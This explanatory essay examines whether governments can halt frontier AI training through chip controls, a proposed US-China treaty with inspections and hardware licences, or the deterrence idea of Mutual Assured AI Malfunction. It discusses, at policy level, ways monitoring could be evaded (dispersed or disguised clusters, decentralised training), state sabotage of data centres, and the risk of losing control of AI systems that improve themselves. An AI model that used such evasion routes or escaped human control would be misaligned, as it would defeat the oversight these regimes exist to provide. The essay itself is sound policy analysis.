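# Can states stop or relocate AI development? Chips, supply chains and the comparison with the Manhattan Project

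## What frontier training needs, and where a government can act on it

The most capable AI models come from a small number of very large industrial projects. A developer such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic trains a model by running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Only a handful of companies make those chips, or the machines that make them, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. Some researchers argue that this dependence on hardware means governments could halt AI development. Others argue that governments can only slow it or drive it into another country.

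### What a training run uses up

A model of this kind is a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights. The chips run a batch of data through the model, compute how far the output fell from the desired one, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat with the next batch until the data or the budget runs out. A training run is this whole process for one model, and a frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale anyone has reached. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, calls a model "frontier" if it ranked among the top five by training compute when it came out.

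Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in total FLOP. An AI chip is a processor built to carry out enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. Analysts usually compare AI chips with Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000, by converting their processing power into "H100-equivalents".

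Take a run of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) names Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above that size. An H100 can in principle perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision long standard in training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, assume that 40% of the theoretical speed goes into useful work, which leaves 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The rest is division:

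- 10^26 FLOP ÷ 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work for a single chip, or about 8,000 years
- 90 days = 7.8 × 10^6 seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 32,000 chips

At the release price, those 32,000 chips cost about $1.1 billion, excluding buildings and networking. Berg and Ho put the power draw of a server with eight H100s at 10,200 watts, so the cluster needs about 41 megawatts, plus cooling. A developer can also use fewer chips by training for longer. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumes that runs may last from two to nine months, and at nine months the same job takes fewer than 11,000 chips. This makes it harder for a government to prevent a run by limiting a rival's supply of chips.

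Data and skilled people are the other inputs, and they are harder to control. The data include text, code, images and, increasingly, practice problems whose answers a computer can check, and anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost. *AI Chips*, from CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, argues that general-purpose software, datasets and algorithms are poor targets for controls, so attention falls on hardware. People are easier to control than data but harder to control than hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier research. A government could plausibly keep track of a group that small, but its members can move abroad.

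Only part of a developer's compute goes into the final training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, split roughly evenly between research and training and serving users. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments. A rule against large training runs therefore has to distinguish between uses of the same machines, and a government that cuts the power also cuts off around a billion users.

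### The largest runs and clusters in late 2026

The largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times as much as the run in the example. Newer models have probably used more. The Chinese financial outlet 第一财经 (Yicai) reported in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026) that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas for the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, its largest training project up to then. If each chip did the work of two and a half H100s, as Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips roughly do, ninety days of training would use nearly 8 × 10^26 FLOP. Both the type of chip and the ninety days are guesses. Even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three.

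A cluster is a set of AI chips joined by a network fast enough for them to work on one training run. A data centre holds one or more clusters and their power supply and cooling. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for the five largest known sites by compute at the end of November 2026. The row below them shows, for comparison, a Chinese site that runs on Chinese chips, with figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The power column leaves out cooling.

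| Data centre | Owner of the chips | H100-equivalents | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle (for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon (for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |
| Horinger | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW |

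Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, could in theory finish the 10^26 run in about two days. But SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor, and a single run does not necessarily use a whole data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Still, a state that detects a forbidden run of this size at such a site may have only hours to respond, compared with weeks in early 2025.

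Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028. Most of the big sites are in the United States, but the same data include a campus in Johor, Malaysia, with nearly half a million H100-equivalents, and one in the United Arab Emirates that should reach two million in 2028.

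### From a design to a data centre

To make an AI chip, engineers at a company such as Nvidia first decide what the circuit must do, describe its logic, and use specialised software to turn that description into a physical layout. This design work takes a year or longer, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Specialists then use the layout to make photomasks, the stencils that carry the pattern of each layer. A chip factory, or fab, builds the chips on a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon usually 30 centimetres across. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern in ultraviolet light onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and chemicals then etch away the material that the coating leaves bare. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), while the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV). The fab deposits new layers and repeats the cycle, through hundreds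 of steps, until it has built the transistors and the metal wiring that connects them. Meanwhile, memory makers stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory, which will sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. After technicians have cut the wafer into separate chips and tested them, advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all AI chips, calls its packaging process CoWoS, and for the H100 it sets six stacks of memory around each processor. The finished unit goes onto a circuit board inside a server, which sits in a rack in a data centre.

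Several of these steps are chokepoints, which so few companies can perform that whoever controls those companies can cut off everyone downstream. An upstream cutoff takes years to have much effect, however, because developers keep the chips they already have. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* counts roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by the end of 2025 and finds that a leading chip stays in use at the frontier for a median of 3.9 years, measured from its release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. If every fab stopped tomorrow, developers could keep training at today's scale for some time, but they could not expand it.

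Data centres, at the other end of the chain, are easy to spot. Epoch AI finds and measures them using commercial satellite images, building permits and the size of their cooling equipment, and an intelligence service can presumably do better.

### Where a state can act

A government's clearest powers are over its own territory. It can refuse permits for buildings, power lines and generators, require a licence for large training runs, or ban them outright. Existing law is much milder. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks" and puts extra duties on their developers. Permits already influence where companies build, if only over short distances. To power Colossus 2, xAI placed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests it may have done so to get faster approval. Domestic powers can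 also speed development up. Berg and Ho calculate that a US national project that pooled most of the country's AI chips and used emergency law to secure electricity could have carried out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027.

A state can act beyond its borders through export controls, which are laws that require a government licence to send listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers. The United States and several allies apply them to AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and the machines that fabs need. Buyers get around these controls mainly through diversion, in which smugglers or intermediaries move controlled chips to a forbidden buyer, and remote access, in which the buyer uses chips in another country over a network and so imports nothing.

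States can also agree to stop together. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. By the arithmetic above, a run of that size needs about 320 H100s for 90 days, a far smaller installation than any in the table. Members would have to locate the world's AI chips and let inspectors monitor their use. If a state refused, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but the draft also allows for action to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its projects.

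A state might covertly disrupt a rival's AI development by corrupting its training code, breaking into the systems that run its cooling, tampering with equipment on the way to the site, or recruiting an employee to do any of these. The victim may not know who did it, or may mistake the damage for an ordinary fault. Lastly, a state might openly attack data centres, power stations or fabs with missiles or bombs. This is the quickest way to put a site out of action and the most likely to start a war. An attack on a fab would also hurt every country that buys chips from it, very possibly including the attacker.

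### Four different outcomes

People who argue over whether restrictions on AI development "work" often have different results in mind. A permanent stop means that nobody anywhere does frontier training while the restriction lasts. A delay means that the same models arrive later. Development can also move, when firms, researchers or chips leave for a country that allows it, and the amount done worldwide may hardly change. The lead can also pass from one country or company to another, whether or not the pace of the whole field changes.

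A single measure can have several of these effects at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might take around six months for the nearest Chinese company to catch up. The pause would briefly delay progress at the frontier, and then a new leader would emerge. They expect a pact between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement to last longer, likely a couple of years, before the next closest developer caught up. The treaty they propose would hold until developers could build superintelligence safely, which they think might take decades. In this debate, a "permanent" stop therefore means one that can last until governments choose to end it.

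The growth rate of training compute gives a rough estimate of how long a restriction on compute would delay a developer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a developer held to a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had is about seventeen months behind, and one held to half is about five months behind. These figures cover only hardware, and better methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, so the real setback may be smaller.

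Some familiar arguments are weaker when these outcomes are considered separately. China still trains strong models, so export controls have not stopped it, but this doesn't show whether they have slowed it. Chinese developers trail American ones, which may mean the controls have affected who leads, but this is little evidence of how fast the frontier moves.

### Three views

Those who believe that controlling chips can stop frontier training argue that nobody can build a frontier cluster without parts from a few known companies. A coalition that included the United States and China, they say, could therefore count the chips, watch the large sites and forbid large training runs. Scher and colleagues, who hold this view, add that the coalition would also have to restrict some research, since better algorithms would otherwise let smaller clusters do the same work.

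Advocates of deterrence think states can hold development back without such a coalition, by threatening to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it can work because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage.

Sceptics think that governments can delay frontier AI training or push it elsewhere, but not prevent it. They argue that chips leak across borders, blocked countries build their own suppliers, researchers and firms relocate, and a given ability takes less compute every year.

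## The view that control of chips can stop frontier training

Scher and colleagues want to end frontier training because they expect it to lead to superintelligence, which their draft treaty defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They point out that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and they think no government should accept that risk. A reader who thinks the danger is far smaller will find the treaty disproportionate. Whether it could work is a separate question that depends mostly on chips.

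Very few companies can make AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the chip supply chain with the one for nuclear material. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that restricts nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making AI chips can be done by only one to three companies.

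Inspectors can also measure compute. Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training, but inspectors who know how many chips a site has, how fast they are and how long they have been running can calculate the largest training run the site could have completed.

### The coalition and the ban

Under the draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, with a veto each. A technical body below it would keep the register of chips, organise inspections and update the definitions. In an emergency, its director could change a threshold for thirty days without asking the Council first. Scher and colleagues give the two countries this much control because no agreement could work without them, and expect nearly all other states to follow, some for access to chips and some under pressure. Including Taiwan, home of TSMC, is diplomatically awkward, but Taiwan already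 lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 pact against the spread of nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip industry.

The rules for a training run would depend on its size. Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer would need no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, it would have to report the run in advance, let officials review the code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Above 10^24, members would ban the run, though the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars or medicine.

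Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as that ceiling allows, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used three times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better methods will get more out of the same compute. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling and published the weights of many of them. No treaty can recall published weights, so the draft would let everyone keep roughly the AI they had at signing, but cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP.

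### Why sixteen chips

The draft would also require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would ever cross the line. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as in the earlier example:

- 16 × 4 × 10^14 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second
- 10^22 ÷ 6.4 × 10^15 ≈ 1.6 × 10^6 seconds, or about 18 days
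- 10^24 ÷ 6.4 × 10^15 ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues calculate that an unmonitored cluster would need 7.3 days for a training run that requires approval and two years for one that the treaty bans. They assume that the chips calculate with shorter, 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's speed, and that training achieves half of the theoretical speed rather than 40%. On either set of figures, the cluster's owner could secretly complete a run that requires approval, but a banned run would take years, giving colleagues, suppliers and intelligence agencies plenty of time to notice.

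Someone trying to evade the rules might spread chips across many small clusters in different buildings. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, if they work together on a task, or if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. This definition covers dispersed clusters, but inspectors would still have to find them. Sixty separate groups of sixteen chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month if slow connections between the groups did not reduce their efficiency.

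### Finding the chips that already exist

Members would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit and move it into a declared site. The paper's timetable is slower for the smallest clusters. The table compares that timetable with the time each size of cluster would need for a training run at the speed used above.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration | Main ways to find it |
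|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, sales records, inspections |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Day 1 | Satellites, sales records, inspections |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews, inspections |
| 100 | 3 days | 290 days | Day 100 | Interviews, payments to owners, sting operations |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Second year | Payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |

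Ten thousand H100s draw 7 megawatts before cooling, so the site needs heavy electrical equipment and gives off heat that satellites can detect. A government might disguise it as another large user of power, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit aluminium smelters to check that they don't house servers. To find smaller clusters, police and inspectors would have to use other methods, such as comparing declared chips with the sales records of Nvidia and the server makers, interviewing the technicians who install cooling systems, paying owners to hand chips over, or posing as black-market buyers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites of around 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

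The table shows that a hidden site with 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in three days, so inspectors have to find the chips before the run begins. They also can't miss many chips. Epoch AI counts roughly 20 million AI chips up to the end of 2025, and one in a thousand of those is 20,000. If each matched an H100, those 20,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

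Somebody would still have to bring the scattered chips together, power them and run them as a cluster, and according to the proposal, satellites should find a site with 20,000. A cluster of around a thousand chips is the hardest case, because it might escape notice and could exceed the 10^24 limit in a month. It would need eight years for a run of 10^26, the size that the largest models passed in early 2025. The proposal's case is therefore strong for preventing secret training at today's frontier scale, but much weaker for enforcing the limit it sets.

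### Tracking new chips

To track newly made chips, inspectors would monitor the plants that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, then follow each chip through packaging, testing, server assembly and installation at a declared site. If a plant refused inspection, the member government with authority over it would have to halt its production of AI chips. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. It allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile factories, including checks on vehicles as they left.

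Members could normally sell chips to each other. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country could otherwise join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. Non-members would normally be unable to buy either chips or the machines. The Council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no member could stockpile enough to develop AI rapidly after withdrawing. Chinese fabs would be inspected along with everyone else's, which American export controls cannot achieve.

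### Telling training from ordinary use

The registered chips could go on running existing models for users, which is called inference, but inspectors would need to tell this apart from training on the same machines. Training takes far more network bandwidth than inference because the chips constantly exchange corrections to a shared set of weights. Inspectors could replace the fast cables between servers with slow ones that still allow inference. They could also measure power use, heat and network traffic, or have the operator declare every job and then rerun a sample to see whether the results match. Belfield describes another check, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips without learning anything about the content of their work. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run.

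Inspectors, cameras, seals and power meters are already available, and the IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, but there is not yet a reliable way to monitor chips from the inside. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Aarne and colleagues (2024) that mechanisms able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions possible in months. More than a year after that estimate, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. The treaty they propose would therefore begin by stationing foreign inspectors permanently in data centres. If that gave too little assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off, which is the most dependable check available but would leave the owner unable to use the hardware.

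### Limits on research, and enforcement

Better algorithms could make up for missing compute, so the draft also restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose models, decentralised training, more efficient AI chips and new ways to manufacture them. Officials would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in organisations whose projects come close to restricted research. The draft cites as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out.

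They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and they acknowledge that a few such people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach unnoticed. Satellite images would not reveal this work, because it does not need an electrical substation. This part of the treaty has the least evidence behind it.

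A member that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection. If the Council approves the request by consensus, the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, which is where the other would most want to look. Each would have to rely on its own spies and satellites to monitor the other.

If sanctions failed to stop a confirmed or imminent violation, members could sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. They would not need the Council's permission, but it would review the action afterwards. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A state could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but only after giving up its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and it would remain a possible target. The authors know that threats don't always work. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation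 Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

### Limits built into the hardware

Inspectors are useful only while the host lets them in. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would place more of the control in the chips themselves and in the supply of new ones.

Their most practical mechanism is the offline licence. Each licence allows a chip to perform a fixed number of operations, after which the chip shuts down or slows severely until an outside authority issues a new one. The chip needs no internet connection, since an official can deliver the licence on a physical device. If a state expelled its inspectors, its chips would stop one after another. The draft treaty's list of possible checks includes a similar mechanism, which would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if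 it could not verify compliance. Scher and colleagues also mention offline licences as a possible addition, along with kill switches that the United States and China could install in each other's clusters.

A more ambitious version seals a second processor in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. The second processor attaches a receipt to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. An auditor can add up the receipts, back to the random weights at the start of training, to get the total FLOP behind the finished model. The hardware can also halt a run that is about to exceed its limit. Other designs would cap the number of chips that can communicate with each other, or encrypt a new model so that it runs only on approved machines.

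On the supply side, chipmakers would report their output to a global registry, cloud companies would check the identity of large customers, and governments would set production quotas, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled drugs.

These controls differ in how soon they could work. Al Ramiah and colleagues think manufacturers could add offline licences to existing chips through a software update within a year, but a well-resourced state could probably defeat that version, and an owner might decline the update. The sealed processors are several years away. Limits on communication between chips could come within a year, but Google DeepMind has since shown that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth it used to need. That result also weakens the case for the treaty's proposal to fit slow cables. For the next few years, then, enforcing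 a pause would still require people on site.

Belfield would use the same dependence on chips to supervise frontier training rather than stop it. Countries could import advanced chips only if their rules for frontier AI had passed an international agency's checks, and companies could get large numbers of them only if they accepted oversight. This requires much less of governments than an outright ban, and it gives them a reason to join that a ban lacks. It wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks that even supervised training could end in extinction.

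### What it would cost, and whether there is time

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up some useful abilities that future models might have, end the American lead, expose company and state secrets to inspectors, and hurt the AI industry and financial markets. They try to limit the damage by allowing existing models to run and research on specific applications to continue. Even so, a company that had just built an expensive million-chip site to train its next model would have to use it to run its old models instead.

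The objection they address most carefully is about surveillance, that a state which registers chips, reads training code and follows researchers from job to job could use the same powers against its critics. In response, they propose narrow legal limits, protection for whistleblowers and less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. They also argue that a race would be worse, because it could leave superintelligence under the control of between one and ten people. That argument will only persuade people who already expect superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone else would be accepting intrusive powers now to prevent a danger they doubt.

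They concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They believe leaders would act if they understood the risk, and they outline a gradual route to the treaty. The two governments would first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, then exchange details of their data centres and give notice of large training runs, then test inspection methods, and only later sign it. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it is slow, and the scheme gets harder to enforce each year.

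In November 2025 Scher and colleagues thought their proposal would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that new methods or more capable models could undermine it. Besides better algorithms, they worry about decentralised training, which would let developers spread a run over sites too small to notice, and about models that can do AI research well. Merely running such a model can advance the field, so inspectors would have to police inference as well as training. They don't know how hard that would be, and suspect it might become impossible. In August 2025 they judged that no existing model obviously posed this problem. Developers have since handed a growing share of their research to AI, so a treaty signed at the end of 2026 would probably need the controls on inference that the draft leaves out.

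### How far governments had gone by December 2026

No government has adopted anything close to the treaty. The United States once required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, under an executive order that is no longer in force. Its current arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, consists of voluntary commitments (the Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence"). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor might make a company train its models more carefully, but the company would still decide whether to train them.

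The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, signed by six countries and ten companies. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States and China did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026).

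The United States and China, the two governments that matter most to the treaty, have at least started talking. *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping urged safeguards and Donald Trump resisted curbs when they met at the White House in September. They still agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

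Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Trump also told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

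A promise not to use AI for certain purposes belongs to the first stage of the route that Scher and colleagues describe. That stage also includes tracking chips and sharing information about AI development, but neither leader announced any such measures. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said afterwards that American labs needed to keep their lead, which the treaty would have them give up. BigGo Finance reports that on the day of the summit, Trump said he opposed strong regulation meant to control and suppress the technology: "Frankly, I won't allow that."

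## The view that the threat of sabotage can hold development back

The draft treaty needs both the United States and China to agree. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think a voluntary halt is implausible, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that the two governments don't need to trust each other, since each can already wreck the other's most dangerous projects. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still strike back.

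They mainly want to prevent an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. This is a narrower target than frontier training. They write that their measures "do not halt but stabilize progress", and ordinary AI services could continue.

### Why a rival's lead looks like a threat to survival

Suppose a developer builds an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A country a few months ahead might reach superintelligence while its rivals were still far from it. It could then perhaps locate every submarine that carries nuclear missiles, or build an effective missile shield, leaving its rivals unable to retaliate. If the country lost control of the system instead, its rivals would be in just as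 much danger. A rival government therefore has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.

Fear of this kind has led people to consider attacks before. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, so these cases are better evidence that states feel such fears than that they act on them.

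### The ladder from spying to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder, which a state would climb only as far as it had to:

1. Espionage: reading a developer's internal messages and breaking into its employees' phones.
2. Covert sabotage: stealing model weights, corrupting a training run so that the model disappoints, or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattack: disabling a data centre's cooling or power, or deleting code.
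4. Physical strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. Wider hostilities: attacks on many data centres at once, or threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Proponents of this view think defending a data centre is harder than attacking one. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and would be hard to expand later. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

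Theft doesn't quite belong on this ladder, because the original project continues and a second country now has the model. A government that steals a rival's weights does narrow the gap between them, which may calm its fears.

### What they predict and what they recommend

The prediction is that superpowers will sabotage any bid for AI dominance, which makes MAIM the default even without a signed agreement. The recommendation is that governments should maintain this balance deliberately. The same three authors make both claims in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they expect MAIM to become the default and then say what the United States must do to make it work. They deny advocating attacks on other countries' data centres, and compare themselves to the analysts who described MAD without wanting a nuclear war. But they want states to develop more ways of carrying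 out cyberattacks on AI projects, so that nobody has to resort to missiles.

Their other measures should keep a limited attack from turning into a war. Governments would agree in advance on the order of steps in an escalation, so that nobody misreads a cyberattack as the start of something larger. They would put large data centres far from cities. They would let rivals inspect them, possibly using AI inspectors that report only whether a site complies, so that nobody mistakenly attacks a site that runs ordinary services such as chatbots. They would also promise not to fortify the sites, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences to keep both superpowers vulnerable. They would have to keep AI chips away from smugglers, since deterrence doesn't work on terrorists. All this is meant to gain time until states can attempt a slow recursion under joint supervision.

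It is possible to accept the recommendation and doubt the prediction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, finds it strange to assume that MAIM is the default, but thinks governments should have the plan ready. Still, a government is unlikely to leave its data centres exposed for the sake of a threat that it considers a bluff, so a good deal depends on the prediction. It needs four premises:

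1. Governments believe that a rival with sole control of superintelligence could dominate or destroy them.
2. They can tell that a rival is getting close while there is still time to act.
3. They are willing to attack, and the rival knows it.
4. The attack, or the fear of it, makes the rival stop.

### Whether governments expect a decisive lead

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that any country will get far enough ahead. In 2025, when they wrote, China was about six months behind the United States and could probably have stolen any model it wanted. They also expect states to be able to protect enough of their nuclear weapons to retaliate. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute that advises the government on defence, adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that superintelligence will probably arrive in many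 small steps and at different times in different fields. He also argues that even a brilliant discovery takes years to test and manufacture.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one, and that most frontier companies are planning for a recursion. A government can't rely on all of them failing. This is a good but limited answer. Deterrence depends on what governments fear, and they can fear an outcome that never happens.

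For the threat of sabotage to hold development back, states have to fear superintelligence. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect intelligence services to be more alert, since they routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it. They are probably right about the services, but a head of government still might not risk a war on the services' advice.

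### Red lines and warning time

In nuclear deterrence the red line is obvious, because a state may own the weapons but the other side will respond if it launches them. AI development has no line that clear. A company might let AI systems do a tenth of its research, then half, then nearly all of it, without any single step looking like an act of aggression. David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft treaty, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that even the developers can't reliably tell when they are nearing the line. Training a model to program better also makes it better at AI research, and developers often find ways to get more out of a model after training.

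Hendrycks and Khoja say they have drawn a line at a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation on their own. They also deny that a line must be precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has yet taken down the US power grid. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas AIs designing their successors would work inside a company's data centres, and this would look much like the company's other work. By October 2026 Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages were arguably visible already, in the amount of AI engineering that coding agents do. A government that waits for a clear beginning may miss it.

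Nuclear powers can also see an attack coming, because missiles in flight show up in time for a response. Jason Ross Arnold sets out four reasons why AI is harder to watch in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025):

- **Misleading signs.** Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms, model designs and uses of data may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that had cost far less than its American rivals.
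- **Speed.** A breakthrough might come and go before an intelligence service had understood it.
- **Dispersal.** Arnold counts at least a dozen frontier developers in the United States alone, many with several sites, and thinks Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate.
- **Spying as a provocation.** An agent who can monitor a rival's model can probably steal it too. Each side also has a reason to spread false information about its progress.

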